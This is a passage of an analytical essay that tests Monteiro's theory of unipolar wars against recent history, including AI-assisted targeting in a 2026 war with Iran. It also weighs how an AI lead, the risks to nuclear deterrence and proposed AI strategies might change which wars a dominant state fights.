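In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) also thinks Monteiro overlooks domestic politics, especially in explaining which countries a superpower tries to remake. Monteiro argues that alliances once turned small quarrels into confrontations between great powers, but Terhalle thinks the mechanisms that now link states are no longer adversarial. He also thinks Monteiro neglects how the links between security and economics affect small states. Monteiro's 2014 book covers economic policy, but mainly towards major powers. If siding with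 Washington brings small states trade as well as protection, that could help explain why so few resist, a question the theory leaves largely open.

Domestic institutions do not obviously make war more likely. Monteiro notes that many scholars expect democracies to settle disputes peacefully, choose wars they can win and finish them quickly. If they are right, a democratic superpower should spend fewer years at war than earlier great powers did, which makes the American record more puzzling. But most voters sacrifice little under the way of fighting that Pfundstein Chamberlain describes, so they may have little reason to object.

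The record of individual presidents gives Monteiro some support. Of the eight presidents from Truman to Reagan, two took the country into a war large enough for the list. Of the six since 1990, four have done so, and Barack Obama would make five if the bombing of Libya counted. They came from both parties and disagreed about most of foreign policy. Anyone who attributes the wars to the character of particular leaders would have to explain why so many of the later presidents chose war.

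Personality also does not explain Donald Trump's decisions about Iran. In June 2019, he approved strikes after Iran shot down an American drone, then called them off. In June 2025, he bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Trump was president and the United States was the strongest military power both times, so neither his character nor unipolarity accounts for the change. Iran's weaker air defences and larger stock of enriched uranium in 2025 explain it better.

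### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of these accounts predict that the United States will fight weak states now and then, so counting wars cannot settle the dispute. The accounts differ about which states it attacks and when.

| Explanation | When war should become more likely |
|---|---|
| Monteiro: no sponsor | When a weak state that defies the superpower has nobody to protect it |
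| Beckley: power gap and interest | When the weak state is much weaker and the superpower cares about the dispute, whether or not it has a rival |
| Layne: temptation | When an attack looks easy, even if the weak state has refused little |
| Domestic politics | After a shock at home or a change of government, with the balance of power unchanged |

Wohlforth's suggestion of matching similar cases from different systems is the most practical test. A researcher could take every serious crisis between the United States and a much weaker state since 1945, including those that ended peacefully, and record whether the weak state had a sponsor. Phil Haun's study of such crises would be a good place to start. If Monteiro is right, a larger share of the crises without a sponsor should have ended in war, even among states of similar strength in similar disputes with Washington. If Beckley is right,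 having a sponsor should make little difference once the researcher controls for strength and interest.

The test would be biased because great powers choose whom to sponsor. They may protect the states that matter most to their rivals, which are also the states most likely to be attacked. The test would then underestimate how much their protection helps.

Syria comes close to a matched case within the unipolar period. In August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and Obama prepared to strike the government of Bashar al-Assad. Congress was reluctant, and Russia arranged for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons instead. Russia sent aircraft and troops to Syria in September 2015. Trump struck Syrian government targets in April 2017 and April 2018. Each attack ended within hours, and American officers used a military hotline to avoid hitting Russians.

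US caution in Syria in 2017 and 2018 fits Monteiro's claim that a sponsor's forces make an attack riskier, although he expected major powers to be poor protectors. Domestic opposition better explains US restraint in 2013, before any Russian aircraft had arrived. Syria therefore supports both explanations, and only a larger set of cases could show which one usually matters more.

China may eventually provide a stronger test. If its navy became able to defend a partner in the Middle East or Latin America, Monteiro would expect fewer American attacks on that partner. Beckley would expect Washington to care more about the partner because a rival was involved, and perhaps to fight over it.

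### Whether such wars are inevitable

Monteiro claims only that structures "shape and shove", a phrase he borrows from Waltz, not that any particular war has to happen. Terhalle nevertheless reads him as a determinist who leaves American diplomats no choice. Monteiro's conclusion is easy to read that way, because he warns that significant conflict will continue for as long as American power remains preponderant.

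Any particular war can be avoidable even though a new war is close to certain over several decades. At the rate of 1990 to 2011, the chance of a new war in any one year is 18 per cent, so most years pass without one. The chance of no new war is about 13 per cent over ten years and less than 1 per cent over thirty. These figures hold only if the rate stays the same whatever governments learn.

The years since the article appeared allow a rough check. At Monteiro's unipolar rate, the United States would have fought an average of 2.7 new wars from 2012 to 2026, compared with 0.7 at its Cold War rate. It has fought one, or two if the strikes of June 2025 count separately. One is closer to the Cold War average and two is closer to the unipolar average, so we can't yet tell which rate fits better.

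Wohlforth thinks governments do learn. He regards the American interventions after 1991 as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity". He points out that, because of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, Washington relied for a time on proxies and covert operations, although its rival and broad strategy had not changed. In 2012 he hoped that an "Iraq syndrome" would have a similar effect.

After costly wars in Vietnam and Iraq, American governments largely avoided starting another war of the same kind for about two decades, though in both cases the caution eventually ended. Eighteen years passed between the end of American fighting in Vietnam and the Gulf War. Twenty-two passed between the invasion of Iraq and the first American strikes on Iran, with Libya the main exception. The longer interval came when the United States had no rival, but two intervals are too few to establish a rule.

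## What a lead in AI would change in the argument

Monteiro thought his theory would survive changes in military technology, except in two extreme cases. A lead in artificial intelligence might reach neither extreme and still affect how likely wars against weak states are. It could change what the superpower expects to lose in a war, what it can find out about other states and which of them it can safely attack.

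An AI-dominant state would be a sole superpower whose advantage rested mainly on its lead in AI. The United States is not one yet, because its aircraft, ships and bases still matter more than its software. But its 2026 wars provide some early evidence.

### Cheaper attacks and expensive wars

In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, a program by the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages. It included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and assessed the strikes afterwards. The military had used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but never before in a large war. According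 to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Maven also recommended weapons for each target, taking account of remaining stocks.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said this was twice the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* describes exercises in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq War. The speed matters more than the staff saved, since 2,000 people are few in a military of more than a million. A superpower that hits hundreds of launchers and radars before the enemy can move them will lose fewer of its own people.

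The speed did not bring victory. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 13,000 targets were struck within a month. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

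AI has so far reduced the cost of the opening attack much more than the cost of what follows. Suppose the opening attack costs the superpower 0.05 of what is at stake, and there is an even chance of a long war that would cost another 0.50. The expected cost of the war is then 0.30. If AI cuts the cost of the opening attack to 0.02, the total falls only to 0.27. With the numbers used earlier for preventive war, attacking is worthwhile only if the total is below 0.25, so the superpower should still wait. Attacking would become worthwhile if AI also reduced the chance of a long war to less than 46 per cent. But officials who think only about the opening attack would favour war in either case, and lowering its apparent cost makes the later costs easier to overlook.

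Voters may not correct the mistake. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that when a democracy fights with expensive equipment instead of large numbers of soldiers, the average voter bears little of the burden, because richer people pay most of the taxes, and so supports more small wars, including some with poor prospects. AI would let equipment replace more soldiers. The war with Iran partly contradicts Caverley. AI did not protect voters from the effects of a closed strait, and both Trump and Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterm elections.

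Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found in 2009 that modern equipment can also make a long war harder to win. In the 286 insurgencies they studied between 1800 and 2005, governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies have less contact with local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. They found the same pattern when they compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, one much more mechanised than the other.

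AI could reduce this problem by translating languages and sorting through reports, or make it worse by encouraging armies to watch people from a distance. The evidence so far is not encouraging. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Officials have told reporters that the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In Somalia, where the American military ran some of its first tests of AI targeting, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived and saw no evidence that it had made strikes safer. But American strikes there also became much more frequent from 2017, so the rise in civilian harm does not show that AI caused it.

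A private developer could in principle restrain a government by withholding its technology. After Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump barred federal agencies from using the company's products, hours before the attack on Iran. The military had six months to replace Anthropic's Claude and kept using it in the war. Sources told *The Washington Post* that the government would have used its legal powers to keep the system if Anthropic had tried to cut off access.

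### Finding hidden weapons programmes

AI seems well suited to the information problem in Debs and Monteiro's theory. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted messages than its analysts can examine, and software can search them for signs of a secret weapons programme. In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection makes war based only on suspicion less likely.

Iran shows how far this is from happening. The United States used its best AI systems against Iran for most of 2026, yet in November neither it nor the International Atomic Energy Agency could say with confidence what had become of the enriched uranium. AI can find a missile launcher in thousands of photographs, but it can't see inside a tunnel from them. Inspectors could have found out what was there, but the bombing had ended their visits.

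Better detection also brings false alarms, which Debs and Monteiro's game leaves out. In the game, the superpower may miss a real programme but never detects one that does not exist. Suppose a superpower watches 20 weak states, two of which are secretly arming, with a system that catches 80 per cent of programmes and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of innocent states. On average it will accuse 1.6 guilty states and 1.8 innocent ones. If it attacked every state it accused, more than half its attacks would hit innocent states. Weak states would also have less reason to stay unarmed if they might be attacked anyway.

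Weak states' AI programmes may be harder to detect than their nuclear programmes. Enriching uranium requires special machines and leaves traces that inspectors can measure. A large data centre's power use makes it easy to spot, but the same computers can run a hospital's records or guide drones. A government can also rent computing power abroad and copy a finished model onto a few disks.

This would matter if a weak state's AI programme threatened to change the balance of power as much as a nuclear bomb does. There is no evidence that any does yet. If one did, the superpower would have the same motive for a preventive war as it has against a nuclear programme but much worse information, and Debs and Monteiro consider that combination the most dangerous.

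### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In Monteiro's scheme, a state with nuclear weapons is a major power because it can retaliate after an attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. An attacker could remove that ability by destroying every weapon at once (a "splendid first strike"), by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by shooting down the missiles that survive a first strike. If AI made any of these possible, some major powers would become minor ones.

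Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI probably will not undermine nuclear deterrence. They explained their reasons in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more worried, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a state with a large lead could be capable of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

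| What the attacker has to do | How AI could help | Why it might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data, and run underwater drones | Oceans are vast and noisy, and recordings can imitate a submarine |
| Find every mobile launcher | Search satellite images and narrow the area to bomb | Nets, tunnels and decoys cost little |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors | Extra decoys cost less than extra interceptors |
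| Cut off orders to launch | Find weaknesses in computer networks | Some bunkers lie 700 metres down, and British submarines carry sealed orders in case London is destroyed |

The attacker has to succeed at nearly all of these tasks at once, without a rehearsal. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, and each attempt were independent, it would destroy all of a 100-missile force less than 1 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. In practice the attempts might not be independent, because one trick that fooled the software could save many missiles, and the attacker could not know in advance whether the enemy had one.

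Pimpale argues mainly that these tasks have been physically possible but unaffordable. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by automating engineering and paperwork, and an interceptor might then cost less than the missile it stops. His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration.

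These figures support a smaller reduction than Pimpale suggests. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of their current total on building and launching. To reach a tenth of current spending, they would also have to cut those remaining costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale's partial answer is that much of the price of bought-in parts also pays for engineering. A star tracker, which satellites use to measure their orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

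Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer the cost argument by saying that the defender does not need to keep up. A state can make its launchers harder to find without AI, by hanging nets over roads or driving the launchers faster.

The two sides disagree less about small arsenals, which matter more for Monteiro's theory. If the superpower had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, it would destroy all of a 20-missile force about 36 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy said in the interview that Washington was discussing a missile defence system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could therefore make North Korea a minor power again long before it threatened Russia's or China's deterrent.

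The reclassification would not depend only on certainty of destroying every enemy weapon. Many academics think a first strike is pointless if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. American governments have long planned to limit the damage instead, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. In the opening paragraph of his 2011 article, Monteiro credited the United States with "a chance at a splendid nuclear first strike" against Russia, yet he still counted Russia as a major power, so he evidently did not think a chance was enough to change its status.

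If AI did weaken several arsenals, more states would be in extreme self-help when they refused the superpower's terms, and weak states would have fewer potential sponsors. Pimpale expects the threatened states to build more weapons, launch on warning of an attack and possibly sabotage the leader's AI systems. In Fearon's terms, the nuclear-armed state would be losing power and would have a motive to act before the loss was complete. That could lead to a war between the superpower and a major power, a kind of war Monteiro considers very unlikely.

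Fear of such a loss could be dangerous even if the technology never worked. Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could reduce a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are less confident in their second strike. Winter-Levy adds that a worried government might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would make its arsenal harder to disable but an accident more likely.

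For now, deterrence limits what a lead in wealth or technology can achieve. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength combined, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The first country to build AGI will not rule the world if deterrence survives.

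### A lead that others cannot measure

Weak states already have to guess what a sole superpower wants. If it had a fast-growing lead in AI, they could also have to guess what it can do. Winter-Levy points out that other states would notice a new missile defence system or thousands of underwater sensors, but might not notice that American software had become much better at analysing data the United States already collected.

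A lead in AI could cause a war by giving the superpower strength that its opponent cannot see. Suppose a weak state believes that a war would cost the superpower 0.30 of the stake and that the superpower would have a 95 per cent chance of winning. The weak state expects the superpower to accept anything better than 0.65, so it offers 0.70. But new software has cut the cost of war to 0.05, so the superpower can expect 0.90 from fighting and rejects the offer. Like Japan in 1904, the superpower could not easily prove its new strength without revealing how it worked.

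A growing lead also makes the superpower's promises harder to believe. If a weak state signs an agreement this year, the superpower may be much stronger in two years and want better terms. The weak state would lose a war now, but it can refuse to disarm or hurry to build a bomb before the superpower's advantage grows.

A visible lead might have the opposite effect. Wohlforth's argument for compliance depends on weak states knowing how badly they would lose, and Delcy Rodríguez gave way to Washington after the raid on Caracas showed her what American forces could do. Iran saw a much larger demonstration and kept fighting. It also learned that American forces could hit 13,000 targets without overthrowing its government.

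The superpower may misjudge its own lead too. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would not, which protects China. But a government may be more willing to trust such a system against a weak state, because a mistake there would do the superpower far less harm.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the danger of an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Weak states are not in that race, but if they expect one country to become unbeatable soon, they have a reason to get a deterrent while they can.

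### What weak states gain

Weak states can obtain much of the same software, because some developers release open-weight models that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that since 2023 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may be different for the models of late 2026, and a developer can always withhold its strongest model.

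A weak state that is only a few months behind in AI software can still be much further behind in military power. Maven was useful against Iran because the United States also had satellites, aircraft, bases and classified data. A weak state with an equally good model would have far less information to feed into it and far fewer weapons to aim with it. It would also need enough chips to run the model in wartime, when the superpower would probably bomb its data centres.

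AI may help a weak state more with hiding than with attacking. Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher whose work Lalwani cites, has argued that AI could make military deception good enough to offset advances in surveillance. A weak government could use AI to plan the movements of its launchers, generate false radio traffic or place decoys where the superpower's software would predict real weapons. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the American military to use AI to support mass, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattack, all of which would also suit a weak state facing a stronger one.

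Cheap weapons can already reach a much stronger opponent. In June 2025 Ukraine, a minor power by Monteiro's definition, smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers at several airfields. If AI let small states guide large numbers of drones without radio links, which an enemy can jam, attacking those states would become more expensive. The preventive-war inequality implies that the superpower would then attack less often.

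The same inequality could work against weak states while they are arming, when the superpower has a reason to strike first. If AI also helped a weak state build nuclear or biological weapons faster, the superpower would have less time to find out and would have to decide on poorer evidence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. Monteiro's theory would fit the first outcome better than the second, which could leave the superpower facing many states it would not dare attack.

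The war with Iran suggests that a weak state's best protection may have little to do with AI. Iran did the most economic damage by closing a strait, which a landlocked country could not do however good its AI models were.

### The point at which the theory stops applying

Monteiro names two technological changes that would make his theory no longer apply. If equalising weapons such as nuclear bombs spread to every state, all minor powers would become major powers, and the strongest state might have so little use for its forces abroad that the world would no longer count as unipolar. If instead the superpower became able to disarm all other states with a splendid first strike, it might become a hegemon, able to control their external behaviour. He calls this "an unlikely prospect".

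He was right to add "perhaps" to his prediction of hegemony, because disarming a state does not guarantee control over it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. American leaders did not want another war and doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack. Winter-Levy also mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted an opponent with far better technology.

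A superpower could therefore reach a position between unipolarity and hegemony, able to defeat every other state but not to govern their policies. Every other state would then be a minor power by Monteiro's definition. Even China and Russia would be in extreme self-help if they refused the superpower's terms, with no state able to sponsor another. His theory would still apply, and to many more states than it does now.

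Monteiro takes the distribution of power between the superpower and the major powers as fixed, and he leaves out how a superpower might become a hegemon. The major powers would be most likely to fight during the change to hegemony, while they still had weapons to lose. If the superpower came to control every other government's foreign policy, no state could refuse its terms, and armed resistance would be a rebellion instead of a war between states.

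## Which strategy would most likely bring an AI-dominant state into war

Unless an AI-dominant state controlled every other government, some states could still refuse its terms, and its strategy would help determine how many refusals ended in war. Monteiro, who did not write about AI, thought every strategy open to a sole superpower leads to conflict somewhere, and he ended his 2011 article with the warning that "unparalleled relative power requires unequaled self-restraint".

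Since 2024, AI executives and researchers have proposed several strategies for a country with a large lead in AI, usually the United States. They do not use Monteiro's categories, but classifying their proposals by his definitions can help identify which wars each one risks.

### Using the lead to change other states

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should use AI to build military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support them. He expected more and more countries to accept, until the remaining adversaries would rather take the same deal than fight a stronger enemy.

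Amodei developed the plan in 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI and refuse to use it for mass repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he wants the coalition to be able to contain repressive governments that stay outside. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

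Although Amodei presents much of this as defence against autocracies, it is offensive dominance by Monteiro's definitions, because it would change both alignments and the distribution of power in the coalition's favour, even without fighting. It is also economic containment, because it would deny China chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also wants democracies' intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

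Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If other countries agreed not to build their own, he would have the United States share the peaceful benefits widely and promise not to attack them with it. This too is offensive dominance with containment, at least until the United States has secured its lead.

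Aschenbrenner compares a lead of a few years with the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. That advantage let the coalition win the war quickly, but it had not persuaded Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait beforehand.

The offer of benefits gives weak states a better reason to comply than Iraq had. The conditions attached to the offer matter too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ruler values the coalition's benefits at 40 and his own, weaker AI programme at 30. If he refuses to join, he expects a one-in-four chance of an attack that would end the programme and cause him a further loss of 60. Refusing is worth 7.5 to him, so he will join unless he thinks the chance that the benefits will never arrive is above 81 per cent.

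Now suppose joining also means giving up the surveillance that keeps him in power, a loss he puts at 35. Joining is then worth at most 5 to him, so he refuses even if he trusts the coalition completely. This is the problem Haun describes, where a government faces a demand it cannot survive. Amodei's condition about repression is reasonable, but it would probably lead to more refusals among the governments the coalition most wants to change.

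A minor power could also provoke a war by seizing a data centre. Amodei notes that some undemocratic countries host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and that their governments could take them over. This worries him less than China does. By Monteiro's reasoning, though, a seizure would suddenly strengthen the minor power and give the superpower a motive to reverse the gain. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the Suez Canal, which was worth far less to Egypt as a weapon than a large data centre would be to a minor power.

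The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is contrary to American security interests. He says some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that won the race would lose as well. If he is right, a lower risk of war is not enough reason to prefer one way of racing to another.

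### Is a ban on others' AI defensive?

Aschenbrenner's bargain depends on other countries giving up superintelligence. Monteiro's definitions have no separate category for technology, so whether such a ban defends or changes the status quo depends on how it affects the distribution of power.

Stopping a weak state from building an AI system strong enough to deter the superpower would count as defensive, just as stopping it from building a nuclear bomb would. But a ban that covered only other states would let the superpower keep improving its own AI and widen the gap.

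A ban on nuclear weapons also doesn't restrict the rest of the economy. Japan and West Germany became rich without a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Advanced AI, however, could be both a weapon and a source of growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI might allow annual growth of 10 to 20 per cent. If an excluded country grew by 3 per cent a year and the leader by 10, the ratio of the excluded country's economy to the leader's would fall to about 52 per cent of its initial value in ten years. If the leader grew by 20 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 22 per cent of its initial value.

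Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to advanced AI than the bomb is, because it can serve power stations as well as weapons. A government that has to give up advanced AI loses a great deal even if it never wanted a weapon, so it has more reason to refuse.

A ban is also harder to impose on a state that already has the technology, because compelling a state to give something up is harder than deterring one that has not started. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem with the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 by recognising them as nuclear-weapon states, so they did not have to disarm before joining. Chinese companies already build advanced AI models, so applying a ban to China would mean compelling it to give something up.

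A ban is defensive if the superpower accepts the same limits as everyone else and the limits preserve the existing balance. If the superpower keeps building and keeps the benefits, the ban is offensive dominance, and also economic containment if it covers a major power. If the superpower shares the benefits, the ban is somewhere in between, because other countries could prosper but would depend on a supplier that could cut off their access almost at once.

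That dependence helps enforce the bargain, because the superpower can end the benefits if the weak state stops complying. It also makes the superpower's promise less believable for the same reason. A country with its own reactors can stockpile fuel for years, but it cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Letting other countries run the model on machines they control would make the promise more credible but the ban harder to enforce.

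Consent would also matter. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the countries that gave up the bomb had a superpower's protection. An AI-dominant state that imposed a ban alone would have no rival to share responsibility for it, and the minor powers that resisted would have neither the technology nor a sponsor.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

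*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different kind of restraint, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It predicts that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI will face preventive sabotage by its rivals, which could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states.

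Their strategy is mostly defensive, since it tries to preserve a balance among the leading states. It contains rivals only at the most advanced level of AI and leaves room for ordinary economic uses. They reject an American attempt at monopoly because China would not wait for it to succeed. Their system is supposed to prevent any state from becoming AI-dominant, so its main target would be any state close to dominance.

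Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare the proposal with mutual assured destruction. The analogy is weaker than the name suggests, because in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, while under the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors it would threaten to attack in response to research. A government would have to find the research, judge it a bid for dominance and act before it succeeded. Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken preventive wars under these conditions.

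In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to rivals, and which conditions would create pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. The danger thus depends on leaders' expectations of AI, which may be too high.

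Suppose a major power would lose 100 if its rival's lead became decisive. Sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of preventing this but brings an expected loss of 20, including the risk of escalation. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if the major power sees more than a one-in-three chance that the lead will become decisive. If it trusted its rival enough to expect a loss of only 40 from a decisive lead, the threshold would rise to 83 per cent.

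The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the sabotage strategy along similar lines. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In the example, assurance reduces the expected loss from 100 to 40, and resilience could make sabotage less likely to succeed. But the leader would have to make its promises believable, and under Monteiro's theory, weaker states have good reasons to doubt them.

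*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome. It adds that if AI took months or years to improve dramatically, China would probably have time to notice and respond. That time would make a successful bid for control less likely, but it would also allow China to attack while the outcome was uncertain.

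Nothing in this system protects weak states. A minor power can seldom reach the superpower's data centres, and the superpower need not fear nuclear retaliation if it attacks first. A balance based on sabotage could therefore keep the United States and China from attacking each other's projects while leaving both free to attack those of weaker countries.

### Restraint and withdrawal

A strategy RAND published in 2026 comes closest to defensive accommodation. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to make the systems its AI depends on more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' military AI, and keep its options open, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. This policy gives major powers little new reason to arm. Its main weakness is that Washington would have to tolerate some advances it could have prevented.

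*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to find that rivals may have reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of advanced AI if they take account of shared dangers, such as misuse or systems that do not do what their makers intend. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported.

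An agreement between the United States and China would lower the risk of war between them, but it might not help weak states. If both wanted to stop others from building advanced AI, a recalcitrant minor power would lose its most likely sponsor, as Iraq did in 1990. However, many governments might more readily accept a rule that both powers backed and obeyed than an American one.

Complete disengagement would avoid most wars over who rules weak states or where their borders lie. But it might protect an AI-dominant state from war less well than Monteiro expected, because the state's research at home could threaten other states even after its troops had left. If a nuclear-armed state thought that this research would soon make its missiles useless, closing American bases would not reassure it for long.

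Geography might also rule out withdrawal. Monteiro wrote that a superpower with land neighbours could not disengage from them, so it might fight a larger share of the world's wars itself. If China became the AI-dominant state and could sustain wars on other continents, it would still share land borders with 14 countries.

### Comparing the six combinations

Monteiro's expectations appear in the second column of the table. The third column extends his reasoning to an AI-dominant state.

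| Strategy | Monteiro's expectation | Extension to an AI-dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance with accommodation | Wars with recalcitrant minor powers, but no military challenge from major powers | Fights over weak states' AI programmes or seized data centres. Sharing benefits should reduce them |
| Defensive dominance with containment | The same wars, while major powers arm | Sabotage between leading states, and disputes with countries that resell chips |
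| Offensive dominance with accommodation | More wars with minor powers. Rising powers arm if it affects their regions | Wars over demands to change a government or its alignment |
| Offensive dominance with containment | More wars with minor powers, while major powers arm | The same wars, and a risk that a major power attacks before the lead becomes decisive |
| Disengagement with accommodation | Regional wars, while major powers arm | Former allies race to build their own AI or nuclear weapons |
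| Disengagement with containment | Regional wars, while major powers arm faster | Policing chips abroad draws the superpower back in |

Monteiro expects the superpower itself to fight most under offensive dominance and least under complete disengagement. Adding the economic choice and AI suggests the following order, from most to least likely to bring an AI-dominant state into a war of any kind:

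1. Offensive dominance with containment
2. Offensive dominance with accommodation
3. Defensive dominance with containment
4. Defensive dominance with accommodation
5. Complete disengagement with accommodation

Disengagement with containment is hard to rank. It is one of the strategies least likely to lead to war if the superpower only stops selling its own technology, but a superpower that punished other countries for selling theirs would in effect have returned to dominance.

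The order changes with the type of war.

| Type of war | Most likely under | Least likely under | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpower against a minor power | Offensive dominance | Complete disengagement | Weak states can still refuse |
| The superpower against a major power | Offensive dominance with containment | Defensive accommodation | Rivals expect the lead to become decisive |
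| Wars among other states | Disengagement | Defensive dominance | Local powers cannot replace the superpower's protection |

As long as nuclear deterrence holds, an AI-dominant state is much more likely to fight minor powers than major ones. If major powers came to doubt their deterrents, the state's economic strategy could matter more than its military one. A superpower that defended every existing border but cut China off from advanced AI might then run a greater risk of a major war than one that toppled a weak government and left China's economy alone.

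The order rests more on the logic of the theory than on the historical record, which contains too few wars to settle it.

Defensive accommodation could also undermine an AI-dominant state's position, a problem that Monteiro did not face. In his 2013 outline, he thought Brazil, China and India would most likely grow richer while the United States kept its military dominance. That is possible if wealth and military power can stay separate for decades, but Amodei expects AI to become the main source of both. If he is right, letting China's economy grow would mean letting it build the technology that could end the American lead. An AI-dominant state might then be unable to keep its position while following the strategy least likely to cause a major war.

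### The case for winning quickly

The best argument against this ranking is that offensive dominance might end the wars sooner. Suppose a superpower on the defensive fights one recalcitrant minor power every ten years for as long as it remains dominant. A superpower that used its AI lead to change hostile governments might fight two wars in the first five years and none afterwards. After 20 years, both strategies would have led to two wars, and after that the defensive strategy would lead to more.

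If the superpower also shared AI's benefits generously, it would be more plausible that every state would comply, as Wohlforth expected, and Amodei's coalition could expand mostly by consent. Delay might also be dangerous, because hostile states could use the time to build weapons that would make later wars much worse.

The argument holds only if victory leads to lasting control, and Downes's findings on regime change give little reason to expect that it would. AI might make occupations easier by monitoring whole populations, but that would require the repression Amodei wants his coalition to reject.

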